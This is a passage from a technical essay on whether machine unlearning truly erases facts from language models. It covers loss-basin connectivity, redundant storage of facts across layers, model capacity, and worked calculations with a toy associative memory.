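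Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked whether barriers reveal how a network reaches its answers. They trained a network on pictures with a small added box whose position indicated the correct label, so the network learned to rely on the box. They then fine-tuned it on pictures without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. In one such experiment, it was right 76% of the time on pictures with no box, but only 24% of the time when the box was in a random position. When the picture was random and only the box indicated the correct label, it was right 83% of the time.

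They next added two terms to the training. One raised the loss along the line back to the original network, and the other made the network respond similarly to pictures with and without boxes. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73%, and accuracy from the box alone fell to 9%, about the level of guessing. Siddiqui and colleagues later tried building loss barriers this way for unlearning.

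This is the best evidence for connecting basins with retained knowledge, because ordinary fine-tuning stayed in the basin and left the old habit in place. But Lubana and colleagues conjecture only that two networks separated by a barrier work differently. They explicitly allow that networks without a barrier between them can also work differently. The argument that an unlearned model still has the knowledge because no barrier separates it from the original is valid only if this possibility is ruled out.

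### Barriers between unlearned models

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) applied the test to unlearning, using TOFU, MUSE, the cybersecurity part of WMDP and three classification datasets. On the language benchmarks, they unlearned with gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. Most of their paths join two unlearned versions of the same original model, made with different random seeds, methods or training procedures. They tested 16 equally spaced models on each path.

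Some of the paths are straight, and others are curves that pass near a third set of weights trained to keep the path smooth. A smooth curve is weak evidence that two models share a basin. Neyshabur and colleagues note that earlier work had found low-loss curves between any pair of solutions, so they defined basins by straight lines.

Scores on the retain set barely changed along most paths, so Cheng and Amiri calculated barriers only for the forget set. A barrier here means that forgetting gets worse partway along the path. The figures below give the largest rise above the worse endpoint, with the average rise over the whole path in brackets. The forget-set sizes come from TOFU.

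| Share of data to forget | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 (4.1) | 9.6 (3.0) | 7.5 (2.8) |
| 5% | 8.2 (0.9) | 5.9 (0.8) | 3.0 (0.8) |
| 10% | 2.9 (0.3) | 1.7 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) |

Barriers shrink as the model or the forget set grows, but Cheng and Amiri note that unlearning quality also gets worse. A smooth path may therefore connect two models that have both forgotten little, in which case little forgotten knowledge could return along the path.

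The larger barriers could arise simply because the model halfway between two unlearned models is closer to the original than either of them, and so retains more of the knowledge they were trained to forget. This halfway model is the original plus the average of the two updates. If the updates are equally long and perpendicular, it is only 71% as far from the original as either unlearned model.

None of this tests premise 2 directly. Two unlearned models could share a basin with each other that the original is not in.

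### The path from the original model

Cheng and Amiri also used MUSE to test models along the line in premise 2, which runs from the original model to the unlearned one. For much of the path, the model behaved almost like the original, and strong forgetting appeared late and only in particular stretches. The model stopped reciting the forget text before it stopped answering questions about it. They describe this as suppressing first and unlearning later.

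The late drop may come partly from how the benchmark scores answers. Suppose the model's internal score for the right word starts 4 above that of the best alternative, and this gap falls steadily to −1 by the end of the path. A model that always picks the top word will answer correctly until $t=0.8$ and then suddenly fail, even though its internal scores changed gradually. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that flat-bottomed basins with steep edges appear mainly on benchmarks that score generated text, and that inside them a model may change its confidence without losing an ability.

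Recitation may also fail first because it is the harder test. If the model gets each word right 95% of the time, it has an 86% chance of getting a three-word answer right but only an 8% chance of reciting 50 words without a mistake. MUSE reduces this difference by giving partial credit for overlapping text, but after one mistake, the model continues from its own wrong word and may drift further from the original text. So the order in which the scores fall doesn't show that forgetting became deeper along the path. Both scores measure the model's output, and 4-bit rounding has restored both kinds of knowledge in models unlearned on MUSE.

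Premise 2 is probably true of the usual short updates that leave a model useful, but the evidence is indirect. Cheng and Amiri scored answers to benchmark questions, whereas the premise is about loss on ordinary text. The distance bound and the results on fine-tuned image classifiers suggest a low barrier, but the BERT results are a reason for caution.

### The path to a retrained model

If unlearning imitated retraining, an unlearned model might be connected to one retrained without the forget set. Cheng and Amiri tested this on TOFU and found that, on forget-set scores, only NPO produced a model smoothly connected to the retrained one. Models from the other methods were not, even when they were about as useful as the retrained model. Cheng and Amiri conclude that only NPO resembles retraining in its internal workings.

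The conclusion about the other methods follows the direction of Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, though a barrier can have causes besides a difference in mechanism. The conclusion about NPO reverses that direction. Chen and colleagues' relearning tests also count against the NPO conclusion, because fine-tuning on retain data alone restored some of the 1B NPO model's forgotten answers but none of the oracle's.

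Connectivity between two unlearning methods is a similarly poor indicator of whether they work the same way. On MUSE's forget-set scores, gradient ascent was smoothly connected to every other method, including RMU, which scrambles activations instead of lowering the probability of answers. NPO and SimNPO were not smoothly connected on forget-set knowledge, even though they are two versions of the same idea.

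*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared 170 unlearned models that handle both images and text with retrained models. In 132 cases, unlearning brought accuracy on the forget and retain sets closer to the retrained model's, but the methods did not achieve this by moving the activations towards those of the retrained model.

Training order also complicates comparisons with a retrained model. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), models that had learned the same data in different orders diverged within a few unlearning steps. Without information about that order, an unlearning method can't guarantee that every model it is applied to will match a retrained one. This limits what we can learn from a path to one particular retrained model, but it doesn't show that the facts are impossible to erase.

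### A shared basin and different knowledge

A loss basin is defined relative to a dataset. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* describes a separate basin for each ability, and the coding basin was smaller than the safety basin in the Llama and Qwen models tested. By the same reasoning, a model that no longer answers a factual question correctly has left the region where the loss on that fact is low, even if it's still well inside the basin for ordinary text.

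Successful removal should also leave the model in the same loss basin for ordinary text, because unlearning is supposed to preserve everything else. Premise 2 is therefore true whether a method erases knowledge perfectly or only hides it, so we can't use it to distinguish the two.

A model with two weights makes this concrete. Suppose a yes-or-no fact has the answer $y$, either +1 or −1. One weight, $s$, stores the answer, and the other, $g$, is a gate that lets it through, so the output is $gs$. The original model has $s=y$ and $g=1$. If text about this fact makes up a share ε of the data, and the two weights affect nothing else, the average loss is

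$$L(s,g)=(1-\epsilon)\,C+\epsilon\,(y-gs)^2$$

where $C$ is the loss on all other text. There are two simple ways to unlearn the fact:

| Update | Weights after a fraction $t$ | Loss on the fact | Rise in average loss | Final weights $(s,g)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gate | $s=y,\ g=1-t$ | $t^2$ | $\epsilon t^2$ | $(y,0)$ |
| Erase the store | $s=(1-t)y,\ g=1$ | $t^2$ | $\epsilon t^2$ | $(0,1)$ |

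Both updates have length 1, and the two paths have the same loss at each point. Neither has a barrier, because $t^2$ is never greater than $t$. If the fact accounts for a millionth of the text, the average loss ends 0.000001 higher, so any reasonable definition of the basin includes both paths. But after the gate closes, anyone who can read $s$ can still recover the answer. Erasing the store leaves the weights at (0, 1) whatever the answer was, which counts as removal even under Deeb and Roger's strict definition.

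The example leaves out shared weights. If other facts also depended on $s$, setting it to zero would raise $C$, and the second path might leave the basin. Whether this happens in a real model depends on how pretraining stores facts, which premise 3 covers. We can't determine it just from knowing that the unlearned model is still in the basin.

Real models in one basin can differ sharply too. MUSE's privacy-leakage score measures how easily an outsider can tell forgotten texts from texts the model never saw, relative to how easily the same test separates them in a retrained model. Zero is ideal, and a large score of either sign means the forgotten texts stand out. Cheng and Amiri joined two RMU models by a path along which recitation, knowledge of the forget set and knowledge of the retain set stayed roughly constant, but the leakage score ranged from −100 to +100.

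That swing may exaggerate the change in the model. Such tests rank texts, typically by how well the model predicts them. When forgotten and unseen texts have nearly equal losses, a slight shift can reverse almost the whole ranking. Even so, the scores that made the path look smooth didn't reflect a difference that matters for privacy.

Models in the same basin can also differ in how easily they relearn. Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of several models along a path between two NPO models, including both ends. When they fine-tuned the averaged model on Wikipedia text, it relearned less than an ordinary NPO model did. Averaging also lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 24.1% to 21.5%, but both are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the drop isn't evidence of deeper forgetting.

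### Barriers without forgetting

A barrier is an equally unreliable sign that knowledge has gone. Frankle and colleagues' two networks were trained on the same images and both learned to classify them, but networks on the straight line between their weights did no better than guessing.

Even two networks that compute exactly the same thing can have a barrier between them. Take a tiny network with two neurons, each of which multiplies its input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. With weights 1 and −1, the sum of the two outputs is the absolute value of the input:

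$$f(x)=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)=|x|$$

Swapping the neurons gives the weights −1 and 1 and leaves the function unchanged. But halfway between the two versions, both weights are zero and the network outputs 0 for every input. This barrier comes only from how the neurons are numbered. Researchers can sometimes remove such barriers by first matching up the neurons of the two networks, and Lubana and colleagues' conjecture concerns only barriers that remain after this matching.

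Unlearning runs from the same starting point probably don't reorder many neurons, but barriers can still reflect how the models were trained. Cheng and Amiri made two comparisons in which the models had the same unlearning objective but different training procedures. In the first, only one model was trained on examples in a planned order (curriculum learning). In the second, only one model used an optimizer that takes the curvature of the loss into account. The largest barriers on the forget set averaged 8.8 and 8.1, compared with 3.0 for pairs that differed only in their random seed. A method that puts a barrier between the unlearned model and the original therefore still needs a relearning test to show that the knowledge is gone.

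### A nearby model that never learned the facts

TOFU offers a more direct test of whether we can infer a model's knowledge from its loss basin, because the oracle and the model fine-tuned on every author share a pretrained starting point and a fine-tuning recipe. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), for example, uses a learning rate of 0.00001 and five passes through the data. Both runs begin long after the chaotic early phase of training, an important similarity to the runs that produced two of Neyshabur and colleagues' fine-tuned networks.

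The oracle is also nearby, three to five times as far away as the usual unlearning updates move the 1B model. For the same curvature, the upper bound on the loss barrier is therefore roughly 10 to 30 times higher than for those updates.

Cheng and Amiri connected the retrained model to unlearned models but not to the original. Measuring the loss on retained data along the line between the retrained and original models would take little compute. If the loss stayed low, the original model, which learned the facts, and the retrained model, which never did, would be in the same basin. That would be a counterexample to premise 4 for facts added by fine-tuning. A barrier would be harder to interpret, because different random orders of the data might have caused it. Training a second copy of the original model with another random seed would show how large a barrier chance alone produces.

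Distance to the retrained model (the oracle) cannot replace this test. *Deep Unlearn*, a 2024 comparison of unlearning methods for image classifiers, found that unlearned models were at similar distances from the retrained model but performed very differently. The best method's models were usually no closer to the retrained model than the original model was.

Facts from pretraining have no such nearby oracle, but Frankle and colleagues' method suggests a way to make one. Experimenters could copy a model late in pretraining, then continue training one copy with a set of new documents and the other without them. If language models behave like the image classifiers, the two copies would stay connected, and the second would be a nearby model not trained on those documents. This would work only for facts that first appear late in pretraining, since both copies would already contain anything learned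 from earlier text.

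## Is a single fact stored in many places?

Redundancy, the first half of premise 3, is easy to confuse with spread. A fact is spread out if recalling it takes several components that must all work, and redundant if several components can each supply it alone. An update can stop recall that depends on five layers in sequence by damaging any one of them, but it has to damage all five if each can supply the answer alone.

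### From a name to an answer

A transformer, the design behind most language models, splits a prompt into tokens and keeps a list of activations for each one. Every layer adds to these lists in two stages. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP part then processes each token separately. If $x_i^{\ell}$ stands for the activations of token $i$ after layer ℓ, then

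$$x_i^{\ell}=x_i^{\ell-1}+a_i^{\ell}+m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds. The model predicts the next word from the last token's activations after the final layer.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe three steps by which a model completes a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". First, early MLPs add many associations with Merkel, including her language, to the activations at the last token of her name. Attention then carries the relation, "mother tongue", to the last token of the prompt. Finally, in the upper layers, attention heads (small units that work in parallel within a layer) use the relation to extract the matching attribute, "German", from the enriched activations at her name.

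In GPT-2 and GPT-J, knowledge about one person sits in several layers and in both MLPs and attention. When Geva and colleagues switched off ten consecutive early MLPs, the share of related words among those suggested by the activations at the name fell by about 88%. Switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. The model still had to extract the right answer from these activations, where it ranked only about 1,000th on average among the suggested words. Preventing the last token from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head linked the name to the answer.

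These findings suggest that a fact is spread across the model, but they don't show whether any part would be enough without the others. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, came closer to testing this by deleting connections between components of GPT-2 Medium. With fewer than 10% of the connections left, the model kept over 70% of its performance on the facts they tested. A small part of the network is therefore often enough, but this doesn't show whether the deleted connections contained another part that was also enough.

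### Backups and misplaced edits

Two findings from 2023 suggested that a single fact might be stored in many places. For the first, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) tested a model with seven billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more, as if it were a backup. In the middle layers, such changes made up for about 70% of the loss in the answer's score. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training and so would have encouraged it to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues remark that this self-repair looks like a waste of parameters, since nobody disables layers in normal use.

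Part of this repair doesn't need a second copy of the fact. Some late MLPs normally push down the score of the leading answer, and they push less when the score is already lower. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads on ordinary text and found the repair incomplete and very uneven from one token to the next. They attribute possibly 30% of it to normalization, which rescales the activations before the model reads off its answer. Let $z$ be the right word's score, $h$ the head's contribution to it, and $S$ and $S'$ the scaling factors before and after disabling the head. The score then changes by about

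$$\Delta z=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z-\frac{S}{S'}\,h$$

If $z$ is 15 and $h$ is 0.5, removing the head should lower the score by 0.5. But if $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score falls by only 0.21, less than half the expected drop, even though no other component stores any information about the fact.

Neighbouring layers may produce a similar illusion. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer added, and cancels more when the addition is larger. Disabling a layer in such a model would also stop the next layer from cancelling part of its output, and this change could be mistaken for repair.

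The other finding is that where causal tracing locates a fact is almost unrelated to where editing it works best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, located 652 facts in GPT-J with causal tracing. This method scrambles the name in the prompt so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see where the answer comes back. They then changed each fact at various layers with ROME, which rewrites a single MLP matrix. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful when the goal was to make the true answer less probable, which is closer to unlearning.

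Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit in one layer can override what another has stored. If so, edits made with ROME and its successor MEMIT may leave the old fact in place, and their success in many layers doesn't show that the fact is stored in many layers. Their success does show that an unlearning update could block a fact in many places without erasing it.

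### The search for a second path

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for redundancy in the enrichment step. They asked which layers must process the name before the model can answer, and whether a different set of layers would also work. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. Each model answered all of its prompts correctly.

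The search first finds where enrichment can stop. The program copies Merkel's activations after some layer into every higher layer, so that they don't change any further. The path ends at the earliest layer for which the model still answers "German".

Next, the program finds which of the layers up to that point matter. It runs the model on a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", and saves the activations. Then it returns to the Merkel prompt and tries skipping layers. Each layer on the path receives Merkel's activations directly from the previous layer on the path, while each skipped layer receives Gates's. If the model still outputs "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary for the answer. At each step, the program takes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the group's illustration, a jump from the raw name to layer 5 fails because the model outputs "English",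 but jumps from the raw name to layer 4 and then from layer 4 to layer 8 succeed.

This gives the primary path. To find an alternative, the program repeats the search but allows the path to end anywhere in the model. Because it always takes the longest jump, it now tends to pick later layers.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of primary paths | 5.91 | 7.97 |
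| Mean length of alternative paths | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean last layer of primary paths | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean last layer of alternative paths | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Primary paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |

(Lengths count the raw name as a step, and layer numbers start at 0, which is why a path can be longer than the number of its last layer.)

Most facts have a compact early path and a longer one that ends much deeper. Skipping layers is less general than the paper's title implies, since two thirds of LLaMA's primary paths use every layer up to their endpoint. Hochman and colleagues also joined the start of a primary path to the end of an alternative one. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen, so some facts have more than two paths. The program tries only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so the researchers regard their count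 as a lower bound.

Gates's activations might have distorted the search by feeding the model a wrong answer at every skipped layer, so the group repeated the search with Merkel's own activations, frozen at the last layer on the path. Path lengths hardly changed, but LLaMA's alternative paths now ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. The amount of processing a fact needs looks like a stable property of the model, but the depth of an alternative path depends partly on the search method.

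Hochman and colleagues also use the result to explain the editing puzzle. If an answer depends on several successive changes to the name's activations, an edit can succeed by disrupting any one of them, wherever the model stores the fact.

### Two routes to one store

Alternative paths appear when a program forces the model to use them. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these deeper layers for enrichment when nothing interferes with it, or they are leftovers from training. A path the model never uses hardly matters for ordinary question answering, but it might matter more for unlearning, because a little retraining could bring it into use.

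A more serious problem is that two paths can depend on the same weights. The search counts a path as an alternative if it differs from the primary one at all, so the two may have layers in common. They also share all the computation outside the name, because the program reroutes only the name's activations. In both cases, attention heads in higher layers still have to extract "German" from those activations. Geva and colleagues found that these heads often store the link between name and answer in their own weights, so erasing that link could disable both paths.

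Some paths may not involve the stored fact. "Merkel" looks like a German name, and a model could infer the language from the spelling without knowing anything about the person. CounterFact was not designed to exclude such guesses. Repeating the search on facts that nobody can guess, such as exact birthdays, would show how often this happens.

Evidence that a model can retrieve a fact in several ways therefore doesn't show that it stores the fact in several places. Studies of individual neurons provide more direct evidence about storage. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports that separate sets of neurons hold the same fact, and that at least one of these sets must be active for the model to get the fact right.

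Each set also stores other facts, so the copies are not purely redundant. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the finding from pairs of neurons to larger groups.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found a different way that one fact can be stored in many places. They asked about the same facts in several formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads that met three conditions. Switching the set off had to spoil the answer. Copying its activations into a prompt with the name blanked out had to restore the answer. Neither step could affect other facts, or the same fact in other formats.

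They found such sets in all four models they examined. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a set cut accuracy in its own format by 29–89% and changed no other result by more than 8%. The sets for different formats hardly overlapped, even when the search allowed overlap. Training records from OLMo-3-7B are consistent with this. In 47.9% of the cases tested, the model could already retrieve a fact in one format but not in another that it had otherwise mastered.

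These sets could still be separate routes from a common store, each serving one kind of question. Elhelo and colleagues distinguish them from interchangeable copies and don't count how many copies a fact has. But the model does use them on its own. When a format's own set was switched off, Gemma-2-9B lost 20–72% of its accuracy when it answered directly, but only 12–30% when it reasoned in writing first. An unlearning update trained on one format may therefore leave the fact available in others.

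### Room for copies

Storing extra copies of a fact uses up some of a model's limited capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models from scratch on invented biographies with random details. A birthday in their data has 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so storing it takes about 16 bits. They added up the bits in everything a model had learned and found about 2 bits per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times, across many model sizes and designs.

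Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this figure, which gives a ceiling on the number of copies. Let a model with $N$ weights hold $K$ bits of distinct facts, each stored $c$ times in separate weights. If a weight can hold at most $b$ bits, then

$$cK\le bN,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c\le\frac{bN}{K}$$

With $b=8$ and $K=2N$, the average fact has at most four copies. The practical limit is probably lower, because training doesn't fill every bit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences in *How much do language models memorize?* and measured 3.6 bits per weight, which would leave room for fewer than two copies. This figure depends on the set-up, however. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for random labels.

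This limits redundancy only in a model that is nearly full. Real models do seem to be short of space. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models on facts of varying obscurity and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models were no more accurate on these facts than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at other tasks. Training data also far exceed what a model can hold. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights can hold 3.6 gigabytes, and Morris and colleagues mention one trained on about 7 terabytes of text.

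But most of that text doesn't state facts, and a larger model may know more because it learns faster from a few mentions. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with seven billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They also found that when each fact appeared only 100 times in training, the model stored 1 bit per weight. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a further factor of 20. Web text contains many rare facts and a lot of junk, so real models may store much less than the limit.

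Rounding weights to 4 bits gives a rough check on whether facts are stored more than once. It cut the capacity of Allen-Zhu and Li's models from 2 bits per weight to 0.7, so a model filled to capacity should lose about two thirds of what it knows. The models that Zhang and colleagues unlearned on MUSE still showed 83% of the targeted knowledge after 4-bit rounding. Those facts had been learned recently, in fine-tuning, and the rounding method was different, but the comparison suggests that these models had unused capacity. If they held 0.7 bits of distinct facts per weight and could have held 2, they had room for about three copies of each fact.

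### Common facts and rare ones

We can also infer little about any particular fact from an average. If 1% of facts had ten copies each and the rest had one, they would take up only 9% more space than if every fact had one copy. So even a full model could store its best-known facts many times.

Repetition alone may not produce extra copies of a fact. In ordinary training, the gradient on the right word's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that word. At $p=0.99$, the gradient is a fiftieth of what it was at $p=0.5$, so once one copy works well, further mentions do little to build another. But gradient descent adjusts every helpful weight at once, so several copies could form before any of them works well. Common facts also appear in more kinds of sentence, so they would use more components if each kind of question needs its own.

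Existing measurements don't yet show whether facts that appear more often in training are stored in more places. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored twice as much knowledge per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact as after 100, but that figure counts distinct knowledge and ignores copies. Hochman and colleagues tested only facts that the models answered correctly, and Elhelo and colleagues say their results mainly describe well-known facts. OLMo's training data are public, so researchers could count how often each fact occurs and test whether facts with more mentions have more paths. Much hazardous knowledge presumably appears in training data less often than facts like the capital of France, so it may have fewer copies.

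### The cost of erasing every copy

Several copies make erasure less expensive in weight distance than one might expect. If erasing one copy takes an update of length $d$, and $c$ equally large copies sit in separate weights, then erasing them all takes

$$\sqrt{d^2+d^2+\dots+d^2}=d\sqrt{c}$$

Compared with erasing one copy of a fact, erasing two requires an update 41% longer, and erasing four requires an update twice as long. This much redundancy can't by itself prevent a short update from erasing the fact, so it gives premise 4 little support.

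Finding the copies is harder, because gradient descent changes only weights that affect the outputs or activations the objective scores. A backup that takes over as soon as the main route fails will affect the output, so further training can suppress it too. A path that the model doesn't normally use, or uses for a different question format, may have almost no effect on the training loss and so survive. This supports the tendency claim but not the impossibility claim. Running Hochman and colleagues' search on the same model before and after unlearning would show whether alternative paths survive.

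## Can a small change erase a fact that shares weights with many others?

According to premise 4, a small weight change that stays inside the basin cannot destroy knowledge that pretraining has stored redundantly and in superposition. We can't check this directly because nobody can list the facts in a large model's weights. But in simple mathematical memories we know where every fact is, so we can calculate how far the weights must move to erase one fact and how much that damages the others.

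### More features than dimensions

A network represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in its activations. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than its activations have dimensions.

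Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Rare features seldom interfere, since they are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

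Facts can overlap in a weight matrix in much the same way. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the idea to a 1972 design by Kohonen. Each fact is a pair of vectors, a key $k$ for the question and a value $v$ for the answer. Their outer product $vk^\top$ is a matrix that turns $k$ into $v$ if $k$ has length 1. Adding up the outer products of many facts gives one matrix that stores them all.

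*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the ROME editing method, treats the output matrix of a transformer's MLP as a memory of this kind. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) shows that gradient descent can produce such matrices when the keys are nearly at right angles to one another. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved that a $d\times d$ matrix can store about $d^2$ facts, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the keys and values are random. The matrix could store only $d$ facts if the keys had to be exactly at right angles.

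### A memory with 10,000 facts

The following example is an illustration, not a model of any real network. Take $N=10{,}000$ facts whose keys and values are random vectors of length 1 in $d=1{,}000$ dimensions, and store them in

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i k_i^\top$$

The matrix stores 10,000 facts in the same million weights, and each fact affects every weight.

To answer question $j$, the memory computes $Wk_j$, scores every possible answer by its dot product with the result, and picks the highest. The right answer scores

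$$v_j\cdot Wk_j=1+\sum_{i\neq j}(v_j\cdot v_i)(k_i\cdot k_j)$$

Two random vectors of length 1 have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt d\approx0.03$, positive or negative. Each term in the sum is therefore about $1/d=0.001$ in size, and 9,999 such terms with random signs add up to noise of about $\sqrt N/d=0.1$. The correct answer scores 1, give or take this noise, while the best of the 9,999 wrong answers typically scores about 0.4. The memory therefore almost certainly answers all 10,000 questions correctly.

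Subtracting $v_jk_j^\top$ from $W$ erases fact $j$. What remains is the sum of the other 9,999 outer products, exactly the matrix we would have had without ever storing the fact. Nothing in it depends on $v_j$, so this is removal even under Deeb and Roger's strict definition. The update has length 1, while $W$ has a norm of about $\sqrt N=100$, so erasure moves the weights by 1% of their norm. The score of another fact $i$ changes by

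$$-(v_i\cdot v_j)(k_i\cdot k_j)\approx\pm\frac1d=\pm0.001$$

which is a hundredth of the noise already there. No shorter update could lower the score of $v_j$ by 1, so in this memory the shortest way to silence a fact is to erase it.

Erasing $m$ facts takes a distance of $\sqrt m$, or $\sqrt{m/N}$ of the norm, which gives a very rough scale for real models. At Allen-Zhu and Li's two bits per weight, a model with 1.24 billion weights could hold about 155 million facts the size of a birthday. Erasing 400 of them would take 0.16% of the norm, which is within the range estimated earlier for TOFU updates on a model of that size. A TOFU answer contains more information than a birthday, and weights do more than store facts, so the true figure could easily be several times higher. Still, the usual updates do not look far too small to erase the answers.

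*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) reports that erasure by subtraction worked in a model that stores facts from its input as a sum of key-value pairs. Subtraction reduced accuracy on the erased fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, against 3.8% for guessing. Accuracy on the other facts rose slightly to 84.1%, as expected when one source of interference is removed. Reading the memory on its own gave 3.5% accuracy for the erased fact, so a later stage of the model was not suppressing an answer still in memory. The test was easy in one respect, because the program could use the input text to recompute the exact vectors to subtract.

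### Equal distances, different outcomes

Other updates to $W$ can be at least as long as the erasing one without erasing anything. In the table, $u$ is a random vector of length 1 that stands for a wrong answer.

| Update | Distance | Score of $v_j$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract $v_jk_j^\top$ | 1 | 0 | Erased |
| Add $uk_j^\top$ | 1 | 1 | $u$ ties with $v_j$ |
| Add random noise | 1 | 1 | No visible change |
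| Subtract $0.7\,v_jk_j^\top$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | About 30 wrong answers rank higher |
| Subtract $2\,v_jk_j^\top$ | 2 | −1 | $v_j$ ranks last |

Adding a competing answer leaves $v_j$ in the memory. If we added $1.5\,uk_j^\top$, the memory would almost always answer $u$, but $v_j$ would still score 1. Anyone could recover the fact by looking at the second-highest-scoring answer or by subtracting the new term.

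Subtracting $c\,v_jk_j^\top$ leaves the right answer with a score of $1-c$. At $c=0.7$, the memory fails an open question but would still pick the right answer from four options more than 90% of the time. At $c=2$, the update moves the weights twice as far as erasure ($c=1$) does, and the right answer scores −1 while the lowest wrong answer scores about −0.4. The memory then never gives the right answer, but the fact is as readable as it was at the start, because the right answer is now at the bottom of the ranking.

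Random noise changes almost nothing, because very little of its length lies in the one direction that matters. Even noise as long as $W$ would change each score by only about 0.1. Chen and colleagues saw similar behavior in Qwen2.5-14B, where random noise moved the weights much further than RMU did but reduced accuracy much less.

Distance therefore doesn't show whether an update erased a fact or suppressed it. The direction and amount of the update both matter. Gradient ascent and NPO have no loss term that identifies the right amount. Both losses keep falling as the answer becomes less probable, so they are lower at $c=2$ than at $c=1$.

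### Several copies of the fact

This conclusion still holds when a fact is stored redundantly. Suppose $R$ matrices like $W$ each hold a copy of fact $j$. Erasing every copy takes a distance of $\sqrt R$, as before, but the combined norm of the matrices also grows by a factor of $\sqrt R$, so the relative distance is still 1%.

If the matrices' outputs are added together, as those of a transformer's layers are, then $v_j$ starts with a total score of $R$. An update could cancel this score by subtracting $R\,v_jk_j^\top$ from a single matrix. With four copies, that update has length 4, twice the length needed to erase them all, and it leaves three copies intact and the fourth reversed. The shortest update that brings the total score to zero subtracts an equal amount from each matrix, which erases every copy. This update would still miss any backup path that is idle in normal use.

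### Overlapping keys and values

A defender of premise 4 can fairly object that random vectors make erasure too easy. Real facts resemble one another. Let $\rho=k_i\cdot k_j$ be the overlap between two keys and $\sigma=v_i\cdot v_j$ the overlap between their values. Subtracting $v_jk_j^\top$ lowers the score of fact $i$ by $\rho\sigma$:

| Fact $i$ compared with the erased fact | $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Loss of score |
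|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Similar subject, unrelated answer | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Same subject, unrelated answer | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Similar subject, same answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nearly identical key, same answer | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |

In the simple sum $W$, overlap had already raised fact $i$'s score above 1 by the amount the subtraction removes, so the subtraction would only return the score to 1. A trained model probably has no such excess, because gradient descent largely stops strengthening an answer once the model assigns it high probability. The subtraction would then remove part of the score needed to recall the fact.

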